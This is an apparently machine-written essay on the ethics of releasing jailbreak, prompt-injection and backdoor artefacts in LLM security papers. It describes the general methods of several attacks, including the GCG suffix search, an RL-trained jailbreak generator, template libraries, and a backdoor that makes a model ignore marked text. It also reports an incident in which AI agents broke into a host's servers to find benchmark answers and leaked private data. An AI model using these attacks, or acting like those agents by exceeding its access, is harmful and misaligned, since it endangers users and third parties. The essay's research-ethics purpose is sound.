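# Releasing attack datasets and tools in security papers on language models, and what ethics statements disclose about it

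## Why publishing an attack on a language model is an ethical decision

Security researchers attack language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, to find out where the safeguards fail, and they publish what they find. Their work usually produces *artefacts* besides the paper itself, such as data, code, prompts, altered models and logs. Some artefacts let a reader repeat the attack on a model that other people rely on, so authors have to decide what to release, to whom and when. They defend the decision in an *ethics statement*, the part of the paper that reports the work's possible harms and what the authors did about them.

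A team that finds a new way to make several commercial models answer requests they should refuse might have three things to publish: a written description of the method, code that runs it against any model the user chooses (an *attack framework*), and several hundred finished inputs that make the attack succeed (*attack prompts*). A skilled reader could rebuild the attack from the description with some work. The code saves that work, and anyone can use the prompts by copying and pasting them. All three would be useful both to someone checking the team's results and to someone who wants a model's help with a crime.

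Research teams have made different choices about what to release. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes its strategy and how it was measured, but shares the full database of successful templates only with the affected companies. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026), published a month later, releases a template library with the harmful content removed, arguing that defenders need to see the patterns that get past current filters. How much protection the removal gives depends on how easily a reader can put a harmful request back in.

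### How a model learns to refuse, and how attacks get round it

A language model first learns to predict how text continues by training on an enormous amount of writing, some of it dangerous. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests, has people or other models score its answers, and adjusts it towards the answers that score well. The model develops a strong tendency to refuse such requests, but it has generalised this tendency from examples rather than been given a fixed rule, and it retains much of the dangerous knowledge. Many developers also add separate filters that check the model's inputs and outputs.

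A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. It typically disguises the request so that it no longer resembles the ones the model learned to refuse, but the model can still interpret what the user is asking for.

In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a job for somebody else, such as a web page or an email. The model follows the instructions as if its user had given them, and the victim is often that user. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) lists, among the possible harms, an injection that causes the attacker's code to run on someone else's machine.

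An attacker needs access to the model's training data or the model itself to plant a *backdoor*. The attacker trains the model to behave normally until a particular trigger appears in the input. If researchers release a backdoored model, anyone who downloads it gets the backdoor.

An *offensive agent* is a program in which a language model hacks by itself, running a command, reading the result and choosing the next one. The target is a third party's computer rather than the model.

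Papers usually measure how well an attack works by its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a human or automatic judge counts as successful. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) divides the number of rule-breaking answers under attack by the number of answers evaluated. It also tests the same model without the attack, which matters because a model may answer some harmful requests when a user simply asks. For backdoors, the rate covers only inputs that contain the trigger. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) mostly used 208 requests from AdvBench, a *behaviour set* (a list of harmful requests for testing whether a model refuses), and had another language model judge each answer yes or no. An answer that only promised to help counted as a failure.

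When deciding on a release, a low success rate per attempt is poor evidence that an attack is harmless, because a misuser needs only one success and can keep trying. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts as $1-(1-p)^K$, where each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*. With *p* at 1%, that chance is about 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 400.

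The same formula applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly marks a failed attempt as a success 1% of the time, again independently. On a request where the attack never works, it will still mark at least one of 90 attempts as a success about 60% of the time. Some of the imaginary team's several hundred "working" prompts may therefore not work, so it would help to test them before debating how dangerous they are.

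### What publication gives, and to whom

Something is *dual use* if it can serve both protective and harmful ends. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (Davis, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to tools, datasets and attack techniques. The idea is much older than language models. Lent and colleagues give the example of remote desktop software, which support staff use to repair a colleague's computer and intruders use to keep access to a network.

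One argument for releasing an attack is that it lets outsiders check the results. An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the researchers allowed and how their judge behaved, and outsiders can't test either very well without the material. Defenders also need examples to test filters and to train models against the attack. *The Trojan Example* (2025) also argues that keeping such techniques obscure favours adversaries, who probably use similar ones already. That may well be right for some attacks, but it depends on what adversaries actually have, and they may be much less likely to have a new automated method than a well-known role-playing trick.

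A published attack on a language model is available to people who would misuse it, and the details that help them most may add little for other readers. For this reason, *ADVERSA* (2026) withholds the exact wording of successful prompts but names the general framings, such as an academic setting or a simulation, that earlier work had already documented. Other researchers can request the full material.

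The arguments for and against publishing an attack are often brief. *Moral Combat* (2026) acknowledges that releasing the mechanics of its attack risks misuse, then calls publication essential because transparency pushes developers to build better safeguards. Both statements are true as far as they go, but a reader could accept both and still not know whether to publish. *Blind Compliance* (2026), a study of jailbreaking as a form of coercive control, also compares the benefit with the risk. It argues that jailbreaks already circulate freely among enthusiasts while few people outside those circles study them, so the paper would probably help security researchers more than it would spread attacks. Readers may dispute this, but it is a reason to think the benefit outweighs the risk.

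Lent and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by the security company Rapid7 that attackers exploited more than half of widely exploited vulnerabilities within a day of disclosure. They use it to argue that defenders, who are busy with other work, need good information quickly. The finding supports caution equally well, since it shows how fast attackers act on what they learn. A patch can fix a flaw in ordinary software, but *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026), whose authors reported their attack to Anthropic and OpenAI, describes jailbreak findings as inherently complex to fix. That difficulty weakens the case for the usual remedy, *coordinated disclosure* (telling those who can fix a flaw, and giving them time, before publishing it), because waiting to publish helps most when it leads to a fix.

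### The Menlo Report

Security researchers usually turn to *The Menlo Report* (2012) for a more orderly way to think about this. David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally were its lead authors, and the US Department of Homeland Security funded it. It takes three principles from the Belmont Report, the 1979 American guide to ethics in medical and behavioural research, and adds a fourth. To apply any of them, researchers start with a *stakeholder analysis*, which lists the people a study affects and the harms and benefits to each. The report's list of stakeholders includes criminals, because they read and use published research.

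In medicine, *respect for persons* mainly means that people take part voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to. An attack paper may have no participants, but the principle also covers people whom the research affects without studying them. Anyone publishing an attack therefore has to check the prompts and logs for information about real people, and consider who might encounter harmful material without having agreed to. *Moral Combat* reports a manual review of its 219 prompts that found no personally identifying information. *The Trojan Example* left out prompts aimed at particular individuals. *ContextualJailbreak* used automatic scoring, so people had less of the material to read.

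*Beneficence* asks researchers to assess harms and benefits systematically, and to minimise the harms and maximise the benefits. Misuse falls most directly under this principle. Researchers should consider how malicious actors might use published results, and whether the resulting harm might outweigh the intended benefit. They must raise plausible risks themselves rather than leave that to reviewers, but they do not have to eliminate every risk, since such a strict rule would stop useful work. The benefits they weigh should be benefits to society, not benefits to themselves such as a well-cited paper or a popular code repository.

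*Justice* concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits. Dittrich and Kenneally discuss vulnerability disclosure under this heading. The burden may fall on the developers who must repair the system, while malicious actors may gain more in the short term than developers or users do. With language models, the burden may also fall on people who never used the model, such as someone who receives a fraudulent email it wrote. In a companion volume, *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research*, Bailey, Dittrich and Kenneally (2013) encourage researchers to publish vulnerability research widely, but only after considering how it could help criminals. They note that researchers can adjust the timing of the disclosure and its level of detail.

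The fourth principle, *Respect for law and public interest*, has two parts. The first requires researchers to find out which laws and contracts apply, including acceptable-use policies, and a model developer's terms may well restrict attacks on its service. The second requires them to document their methods, data, results and ethical reasoning, and to make these available responsibly. This favours release, though *The Menlo Report* subjects data sharing to controls that follow from beneficence. A team that publishes its method, withholds its prompts and explains why can fairly claim to have honoured both principles. Withholding the prompts without explanation is harder to reconcile with the fourth principle.

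As Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, point out, the Department of Homeland Security has since marked the report as archived without replacing it. Researchers still use it. In September 2026 the cipher attack paper gave the report's recommendations as one reason for disclosing its findings to the companies. The report was only ever guidance, so archiving it removed no legal duty, but the field's common reference dates from 2012 and has no successor that deals with language models.

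### Why university review boards rarely decide

A university researcher with an ethical doubt would normally go to the institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, but the board often can't help with an attack paper. American boards work under a federal regulation known as the Common Rule. Two provisions in the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), published by the US Department of Health and Human Services, mostly explain why these boards often can't help.

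One provision defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains or uses. A language model is not a living individual in this sense. The other provision applies even when people take part, for instance as paid raters who read the model's answers. Under it, boards should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks for which they are responsible. A board could ask whether reading the answers distresses the raters, but its remit does not cover what a stranger does with the published prompts a year later.

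Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that many ethics boards decline to review AI research that has no human subjects. Boards can also fail to recognize human subjects. In the "hypocrite commits" study, researchers tested whether they could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software by experimenting on the Linux kernel without its developers' consent. Peer reviewers advised them to consult their board, which ruled that the work did not involve human subjects. A leading security conference accepted the paper, but the researchers withdrew it after an outcry. Sri Ramulu and colleagues treat the case as evidence that a board's ruling may not be sufficient guidance. They add that boards often lack the expertise to judge security research, and that some researchers outside the United States have no board to consult.

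SACHRP, an advisory committee to the US health secretary, takes a broader view of a board's job. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), it urged boards to identify and reduce risks to people who are not research subjects, and observed that many already do. Its advice covers only studies that come before a board, and only risks greater than those of ordinary life. The committee looks to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors to address harm from research on data that identifies nobody.

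Bailey and colleagues point to another form of oversight, the biosafety committees that oversee work on pathogens. These have more specialists than an ordinary board and match their scrutiny to the level of hazard. Bailey and colleagues thought something similar might eventually suit the riskier kinds of computing research. Stanford University has tried a different approach, designed by Bernstein and colleagues, in which researchers applying to a large AI funding programme get no money until they have discussed their project's risks to society with a panel. The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year, and dual use was among the concerns it raised most often. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% felt that the panel had influenced their project's design.

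Bernstein and colleagues prefer ethics review at the grant stage to requirements at publication, which come after the researchers have made all the important decisions. That seems right for most research, but attack papers are a harder case because the prompts do not exist at the grant stage. A panel can ask for a release plan, but nobody can judge how much harm several hundred working prompts would do if misused until the team has made them. By then, the people in a position to judge are mainly the authors, followed by the conference reviewers who read the ethics statement.

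## What papers release, what they withhold, and how they restrict access

Authors rarely have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing, because they can treat each kind of artefact differently.

### The parts of an attack paper

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) reviews the artefacts of 22 studies of attacks on AI agents and sorts them into four types: code, attack prompts (together with the programs that generate them), datasets or test cases, and evaluation scripts. These types are useful for repeating a study but too broad for deciding what to release, because they group finished prompts with prompt generators, which take more skill to misuse. The table below uses finer categories. A *template* is an attack prompt with a blank for the harmful request. *Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and change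 the model.

| Artefact | Who could misuse it, and with what skill | What other researchers lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour set | Anyone can read it, but it contains only requests, with no answers and no way past a refusal | A common list on which to compare attacks and models |
| Method description | Someone who can program, or who can direct a coding agent | The explanation of how the attack works |
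| Attack code | Someone who can install software and has access to a model | Settings and small choices that the text leaves out |
| Template | Anyone who can type a request into the blank | The wording that defenders need to recognise, and a way to test it on new requests |
| Attack prompt | Anyone who can copy and paste | The chance to rerun the same test |
| Model output | Anyone who can read, with no attack needed | The evidence that an attempt really succeeded |
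| Automatic judge | Someone building an automated attack, who needs a score to improve against | The standard of success behind the reported rate |
| Altered model weights | Someone who can run a model, or who uploads it under an innocent name | A specimen on which to test detection methods |
| Logs | Varies with the content, which may include prompts, outputs and working exploits | The number of attempts, the failures, and what an agent did at each step |

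Releasing an automatic judge can help attackers even though it only grades answers, because automated attacks improve by trial and error and need a way to tell which attempts worked. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, trained a language model to write jailbreaks. The model produced many candidates, a judge scored the target's answers, and the team trained the model to prefer the candidates that scored well. Both the judge and the harmful requests came from earlier public work. The team trained on 60 of the 100 requests in the behaviour set of JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, and kept the other 40 for testing.

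Withholding judges would still do more harm than good. Limbach and colleagues also had a person check answers the judge had marked as harmful, and found that automatic judges can overstate an attack's success rate by up to 213%, or roughly threefold. Outsiders are unlikely to find an error that large without the judge or the answers it graded.

A model's answers to attack prompts are awkward to release. If the attack worked, the answer is the harmful text, and someone who wants to misuse it no longer needs the attack. The answer is also the only direct evidence that the attack worked. A reasonable compromise is to publish the judge's verdicts and let a few outsiders read the answers behind them, though this helps only if the outsiders do read them.

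Logs can combine all of these risks. An offensive agent's log may contain a working exploit, meaning the steps that break into a particular piece of software. In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack and repair software with non-public flaws, some of them unpatched. They withhold the agents' logs, exploit instructions and patches. A patch is a defence, but it also shows where the flaw is. In one round of their experiment, a repair stopped the original exploit, but the attacking agent then read the repair, and an attack succeeded in a later test.

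Even a complete release does not guarantee that others can repeat a result. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* points out that a rerun may depend on a company's model, on an interface that has since changed, or on chance. It may also depend on the company's permission. OpenAI suspended the account of Limbach and colleagues during preliminary experiments, although the team had a research access grant for this kind of testing, and another team with all the same files could be suspended too. Authors who say they must publish their prompts so that others can check the results therefore have a stronger case when the target is a model that anyone can download and keep, because prompts may soon be of little use for checking results on a commercial model that its developer updates every few months.

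### Full release

In a full release, authors post the material on a public site and nobody checks who downloads it. JailbreakBench did this in 2024 with a repository of the prompts behind the attacks on its leaderboard. It did so because, according to its website, some earlier studies had withheld their prompts or code, which made their results hard to reproduce. Other researchers were using the prompts within two months of JailbreakBench's first version.

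In November 2024, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the JailbreakBench prompt repository as public and last changed that month. The repository carried the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and share the contents with almost no conditions. According to the main JailbreakBench software's documentation, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, the repository holds every jailbreak that researchers have submitted. The documentation also explains how to load the jailbreaks for a given attack and model. In August 2025, Ecosyste.ms still listed the main repository as active, though it had last changed in April. As far as these records show, the project has kept to its policy of openness. Researchers wrote the prompts in the 2024 record for models from that year or earlier, which probably limits their use against current models.

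The authors alone decide whether to make a full release, and they can't reverse it. By November 2024, GitHub users had made seven copies of JailbreakBench's prompt repository under their own accounts. Deleting the original would not necessarily have removed those copies.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) takes a similar approach to attacks on agents. It promises to release its evaluation framework, setup instructions and all its attack test cases. The authors judge that the security benefit of including the test cases outweighs the risk of misuse. Test cases suit release better than most material because someone who builds an agent can run them against it before customers use it. With only a written description, each builder would have to recreate them.

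### Publishing the tool and keeping its output

Papers often compromise by releasing the program that finds attack prompts but withholding the prompts it found. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. Its program starts from human-written jailbreak templates, varies them automatically, and keeps the variants that work.

A May 2026 copy of their repository contains the program, the harmful questions, the handwritten starting templates, the models' responses with the team's labels, and a link to the trained judge. The authors cite ethical concerns for leaving out the new templates the program found, which they offer by email to interested researchers. They add that readers can "use the code in this repository to generate your own adversarial templates".

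In that sentence, the authors are candid about how little the restriction prevents. Anyone who can run the program can generate similar templates with some computing time and queries to a model. People who can't run it have to find templates elsewhere. The authors also acknowledge that some of their labels are wrong and ask readers to report mistakes, which readers can do only because the responses are public.

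Limbach and colleagues make the same choice three years later and give a more precise reason. They plan to release their code and trained attack model without access restrictions, but withhold the prompts the model wrote and the answers it obtained, "since using them requires no technical skill or compute". The principle is sensible, but the model they plan to release is built to write such prompts, including prompts for harmful requests that it never saw in training.

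The attack model is also effective. The team tested it against GLM-5.3-Flash, a commercial model whose developer adds its own filter. A version trained only against a different, openly available model succeeded at least once on 92.5% of the test requests, with 128 attempts at each. An automatic judge counted these successes, and such judges overcount, but success rates against GLM-5.3-Flash were still high after the team's human check. The attack model has about eight billion parameters, small enough for many hobbyists to run.

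So the withheld prompts are a sample of what the public model can produce on demand. Withholding them prevents casual copying from the authors' files, which is useful and hinders other researchers little, but only until one person with moderate skill runs the model and posts the results. The team's stronger argument is that the attack adds only marginal risk beyond existing jailbreaks, and that argument has to justify releasing the model as well as the code.

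### Redaction

Authors can also publish an artefact with the dangerous parts removed, so nobody has to vet the readers. This works only if they remove something a misuser doesn't already have.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* presents UniAttack, a framework that extracts the effective elements of several known attacks and combines them into new templates. The cleaned template library replaces each harmful request with a placeholder but keeps the wording around it. Misusers already have their own requests, so this redaction leaves them the part of the attack that took research to produce.

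The rest of the repository makes the placeholders even easier to fill. It includes a set of harmful requests derived from AdvBench and a demonstration program that runs once the user enters a key for a model. In the authors' tests, UniAttack also needed few calls to the target model, averaging between 1.01 and 2.81 per success, depending on the model. The cleaning usefully spares readers an accidental encounter with harmful text, but it does very little to protect the people whom misuse might harm.

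*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) redacts a different part, the technical details in the models' answers. The study catalogues 41 ways in which language models turn innocent-looking input into risky output, and some of the answers resembled malicious programs or plans for an intrusion. Schwarz replaces concrete system calls, file paths, credential locations and similar details with neutral placeholders, but keeps the order of the steps so that readers can see how the model's answer escalated. A competent programmer might fill these gaps without much trouble. Someone who can't program would struggle to do so unaided, but a coding assistant would make it easier.

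This version of redaction protects more, but it also makes the scoring harder to check. Schwarz's rules count an answer as an escalation when it contains concrete elements, such as real commands or file paths, and exclude vague pseudocode. The redaction removes those concrete elements, so a reader of the public version can understand the rules but can't check whether Schwarz applied them correctly. The study therefore also needs some way to show the originals to somebody.

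### Requests, gates and tiers

A *gated release* gives access only on request or under conditions. In its simplest form, the paper invites readers to write to the authors, who decide whom to trust. Access to GPTFUZZER's templates, as described in 2023, required a verified educational email address. Such an address shows where somebody works or studies, but not what they want the templates for. This requirement would also exclude Schwarz, an independent researcher.

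Requests can also go unanswered because authors change jobs or lose interest. A paper can't show whether its authors keep their promise to share material on request, because they make it before the first request arrives. To find out how often such promises in attack papers are kept, somebody would have to write to many authors and count the answers. Authors could make this easier by posting a running total of requests received, granted and refused.

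Heldt and colleagues invite researchers to apply for controlled access to their test environments and promise to help with a full rerun, subject to safeguards and to the disclosure of the flaws. While the paper is under anonymous review, applicants can send requests through the conference. In the meantime, the team publishes anonymised results and the scripts that produce its tables, so anyone can check the arithmetic, but researchers must apply for access to check whether the agents achieved those results.

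Researchers also restrict access to keep their tests valid, a reason unrelated to crime. If they publish a test with its solutions, future models may learn the solutions in training or look them up online. The test then stops measuring how well a model handles a problem it hasn't seen. This would apply even to harmless puzzles, so a restriction in a security paper doesn't always mean that the withheld material is dangerous.

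With a gated repository, people request access on a hosting site, and the owner must approve them before they can download. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, gates a set of models in a similar way. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, trained them with a backdoor that makes them ignore any text between two particular markers. If a company used such a model to review code or sift through security alerts, the model would not report any passage that an attacker had marked.

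Russinovich openly releases the detection tools and the programs that generate the training data. The backdoored models are available only for research, and each request needs approval, because the models are "directly usable artifacts". The ethics section doesn't say who approves requests or on what grounds, but it reports that Microsoft's responsible-AI review approved the release.

The argument for publishing the method is that an attacker needs little to reproduce it, "a fine-tuning API and one idea", while a defender who wants to audit a model depends on details that are easy to get wrong. That seems right about the method, but it also means that restricting access to the models mostly just makes an attacker pay to train their own. The cost is modest for the smallest model, at 4 billion parameters, and much higher for the largest, at 120 billion.

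Restricting access to the finished models still helps against someone who would upload one under a harmless-sounding name. But that person would be using markers the paper describes, so a suspicious customer could hide a few facts between those markers and ask the model about them. With eight such questions, a model without the backdoor recovered all eight facts and a backdoored one recovered none. Someone who retrains a model can choose different markers, and Russinovich's attempts to discover unknown markers from scratch failed. A patient attacker therefore gains more from the open training material than from the restricted models.

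Access restrictions don't control what happens after a download. An approved researcher can pass on a copy, lose a laptop or leave files on a shared server. The hosting site can also be breached. Heldt and colleagues recount an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI agents, running with reduced safeguards, broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The agents were looking for solutions to a benchmark, and they also copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Authors who restrict access should probably assume that the material may still leak and consider whether they could accept that.

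Schwarz divides the material into two formal tiers. The public tier has the protocol, the redacted prompts, the scoring rules and the summary figures. The restricted tier has the full transcripts, which go to peer reviewers under confidentiality and to the affected companies. Reviewers can use the transcripts to check the scoring, and companies can use them to test their repairs. Nobody else has a regular way to apply for them, so outsiders can't check the scoring, and the arrangement leaves out a university group that wants to test a new defence against the same material.

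It also requires later readers to trust that the reviewers checked. Schwarz partly addresses this with a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the archive that would no longer match if anyone altered a file. Reviewers and affected companies can request this code and later confirm that they all received the same data. Printing it in the paper would be better, because it would reveal nothing about the contents and would let an auditor who gained access years later confirm that the archive was the original.

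*ContextualJailbreak* shares its full database of successful templates only with the affected companies. These companies have a good reason to study the templates, but much less reason to tell the public if the published success rates turn out to be wrong.

*Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* puts its logs in a password-protected archive inside an otherwise public repository. The authors intend the password only for reviewers, but they put it in the *open science appendix*, the part of a paper that lists its artefacts and how to get them. Appendices normally become public along with the paper, so the password stays private only if the authors remove it before publication. Even then, anyone who keeps the review copy still has it. Sending the password through the conference's system would have avoided the problem.

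### Delay

Authors can also delay a full release. Who benefits depends on the reason for the delay. Heldt and colleagues tie their restrictions to coordinated disclosure, so the material stays private while developers may still be fixing the software.

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* promises to release its artefacts after a conference accepts the paper. Acceptance follows the conference's calendar regardless of whether anyone has fixed anything, so any time the delay gives defenders is accidental. Waiting may suit the authors, who keep their material to themselves until then, but it leaves the release in doubt if the conference rejects the paper.

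The paper by Limbach and colleagues is unclear about whether its code and models are already public. Its abstract says they are available on two public sites, but its reproducibility statement says the authors intend to release them upon acceptance. A reader can't tell from the paper whether the attack model is already in circulation, which matters to anyone who runs a service it might target. Stating a release date, or tying the release to an event that outsiders can observe, would remove the doubt.

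### Rebuilding an attack from the paper

All of these restrictions depend on the assumption that readers can't easily recreate what the authors hold back. That assumption has become much weaker for attack code. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents turn a jailbreak paper into working code. They wanted to keep benchmarks up to date, and adding each new attack by hand can take engineers weeks or months. The team's slides for ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, cite a dataset of 258 jailbreak papers from 2022 to 2024 alone.

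One agent reads the paper and writes a specification, copying any prompt templates word for word. Another agent writes the code, and an auditing agent compares it with the specification line by line and sends it back for correction, up to a fixed number of rounds. The system runs the finished attack, matching the paper's conditions as closely as it can, and compares the success rate with the published one. If the rebuilt attack's rate is more than ten percentage points lower, a longer-running agent gets one attempt to repair it.

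The team rebuilt 30 attacks in this way, at an average of 28 minutes each and with no human programming. On average, the rebuilt attacks scored 0.26 percentage points above the published rates, but this understates the gaps because results that were too high cancel those that were too low. The typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points, and the extremes were 16 points below and 20 above. Gaps of this size would matter to a scientist comparing two similar attacks, but hardly to someone misusing one.

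For 22 of the 30 attacks, the agents could consult the original authors' published code. For the other eight they had only the paper, as they would if the code had been withheld. The averages combine the two groups, so they don't show how much worse the agents did without code. But only two of the 30 rebuilt attacks fell more than ten points short of the published rate, so at least six of the eight built from the paper alone came within ten points of it or exceeded it.

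*CIPHER* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for attacks on image generators, which are harder to rebuild because the code also has to produce, filter and judge images. Its agents rebuilt 11 attacks, four of them from the text alone, with an average error of 3.3 percentage points and no manual rewriting of code. The system also stores and reuses implementations that pass its checks, so each rebuilt attack can make later ones easier to rebuild. As this store grew, the rebuilt version of one attack set aside for testing rose in success rate from 45.3% to 57.0%.

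Both teams chose which attacks to include, and Fang and colleagues took only papers that report results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench. The agents may well fail on a vaguely written paper outside that group. But the published figures probably understate what a reader could do now, because Fang and colleagues ran their main agents on Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.1 Codex, and by October 2026 Heldt and colleagues were already testing GPT-6 Sol. Fang and colleagues have also put their system's code on GitHub, so a reader does not need to build one.

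When a paper explains its method fully and prints its templates, withholding the code may delay an attacker by only about half an hour. It can still hinder honest researchers, because the original code contains details that the text omits, such as how often the attack retries after a failure. For the restriction to matter, authors would have to leave the templates out of the text as well. *ADVERSA* partly does this by withholding the exact wording of its successful prompts. Reviewers would then need access to the withheld parts to see the whole attack they were judging.

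The rebuilding studies provide much less evidence about flaws in particular pieces of software. Heldt and colleagues don't name the undisclosed software in their study, and they identify even the type of weakness only by labels such as "Group 1", so an agent that read the paper would have almost nothing to work from. Finding the flaws isn't easy either. The agents in the study had access to the software, and some had hints about where to look, but their average attack scores still ranged from 0.19 to 0.60 out of 1 across the five test environments. Someone with only the paper would first have to work out which software to attack.

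## Estimating the harm that a release adds

People who want to misuse language models can already find jailbreaks online, and AI agents can rebuild many attacks from the text of a paper. Authors deciding whether to release an attack dataset or tool therefore need to estimate the release's *added harm*, which is the harm they expect with the release minus the harm expected from what is already public.

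### A formula and an example

Would-be misusers differ in skill and in the damage they want to do, so it helps to divide them into groups. For a group *g*, let $N_g$ be the number of people in it, $p_g$ their chance of success with what is already public, $q_g$ their chance once they also have the release, and $h_g$ the average harm from one success. Let $B$ be the harm that the release prevents by improving defences. The added harm is then

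$A = \sum_g N_g\,(q_g - p_g)\,h_g - B$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want to misuse a model and 100 of them already succeed. With the attack code, 120 would succeed, and with finished attack prompts, 200 would. Releasing the code therefore adds 20 successes and releasing the prompts adds 100, before counting any benefit to defenders. If somebody runs the code and posts the prompts it produces, releasing the code also adds about 100.

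Now suppose developers use the released prompts to improve their filters, and everyone's chance of success falls to 9%. That leaves 90 successes, ten fewer than if the team had published nothing. A dangerous release can reduce total harm because a better filter also stops people who would have succeeded without the release. But if the developers could have built the same filter from a private copy of the prompts, there would have been 90 successes without the dangerous period in between. A public release therefore needs to do better than the best restricted release, not just better than no release.

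The average can also obscure who causes most of the harm. If one of the 20 extra successes from the code belongs to a professional fraudster who does 100 times as much damage as each of the others, that person causes about 84% of the extra harm.

Nobody knows these numbers for a real attack. The formula is still useful because authors who use it have to say which number they think is small, and each claim needs different evidence. "Few people would bother" is a claim about $N_g$, "they can do this already" is a claim about $p_g$, and "the answers are useless" is a claim about $h_g$ or $q_g$.

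### Who gains from a publication

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) helps explain the difference between $q_g$ and $p_g$. A publication helps a misuser only if they can apply the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. The people who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to use the work but not to have discovered it.

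Who a release helps depends on what it contains. A new insight mostly helps skilled people who were close to finding it themselves, while code and finished prompts also help people with less skill. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an extreme case in ordinary software, where the right exploit code lets someone with very little expertise break in. They wrote before coding agents could rebuild attacks from papers, which probably means that method descriptions now help people with much less skill too.

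Authors often point out that governments or organised criminals could develop an attack themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one must consider all the wrongdoers, including the many with less talent and computing power. In the formula, a group with $p_g$ near 100% contributes almost nothing to added harm, but we can't infer from that group that $p_g$ is also high for the others.

They also reject the excuses that another research team would soon publish the same thing and that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. They want researchers to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This conflicts with the formula, which compares one release with what is already available. The formula is the right tool for predicting what a particular release will do. The field-wide question is useful because, if every team relied on the formula, many releases that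 each add a little harm could together add a great deal.

### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives a six-step procedure for estimating *marginal risk*, its term for the risk that something adds to what society already faces. The procedure was designed for models whose weights anyone can download. The table applies each step to an attack instead.

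| Step | Question for an attack release |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would use this artefact, for what, and with what resources? |
| Existing risk | How often do those people succeed with attacks they can already find? |
| Existing defences | Which filters, account checks or laws already stop them? |
| Evidence of marginal risk | What shows that the release would raise their success? |
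| Ease of defence | Can developers block the attack, how soon, and does the release help them? |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Which guesses would change the decision if they were wrong? |

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They add that an incomplete analysis may still reach the right answer, but it can't by itself establish that open models increase the risk. One of their examples is that language models can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information is on the public internet.

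The framework can easily favour release, because evidence of marginal risk is hard to get for an attack that nobody outside the team has used. A lack of evidence is then due to the attack's novelty and is little guide to its danger. Authors could collect some evidence themselves. They could give one group of volunteers the public jailbreaks and another group the new prompts, use harmless stand-ins for the dangerous requests, and compare how often each group succeeds.

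Stating the assumptions behind an estimate also lets later readers see when it is out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, on the stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Anyone relying on that judgement today should first check whether the assumption still holds.

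### The 2023 argument for full disclosure

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used a few sentences to defend releasing a powerful attack. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), automatically searches for a string of text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model likely to comply. They ran the search on small open models and found that the strings also worked on commercial ones, succeeding up to 84% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but only 2.1% on Claude. They released the code and the AdvBench requests. They wrote that they avoided quoting full prompts, but their appendix includes complete screenshots of some successful attacks.

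"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" says in its ethics statement that its techniques are easy to implement, that similar ones had already appeared in the literature, and that any dedicated team would eventually discover them. It also says the release added little direct harm "for the time being" because handmade jailbreaks already circulated widely.

When a method is easy to implement, withholding the code would achieve little once the paper is out, which supports releasing the code. But ease of implementation also suggests that publishing the paper itself adds more harm, because more people can use the method after reading about it.

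The claim about similar methods is misleading because, although GCG's components were already known, it worked much better than earlier methods. GCG closely resembles AutoPrompt, an earlier method, but at each step it considers changing any part of the string, whereas AutoPrompt picks one position in advance. In a test on one open model, that small difference raised the rate at which the attack produced an exact harmful target text from 25% to 88%. Two other earlier methods never produced one. Other researchers had reported that automatic search did not give them reliable attacks. So before this paper, a misuser could read about similar methods but could do little with them.

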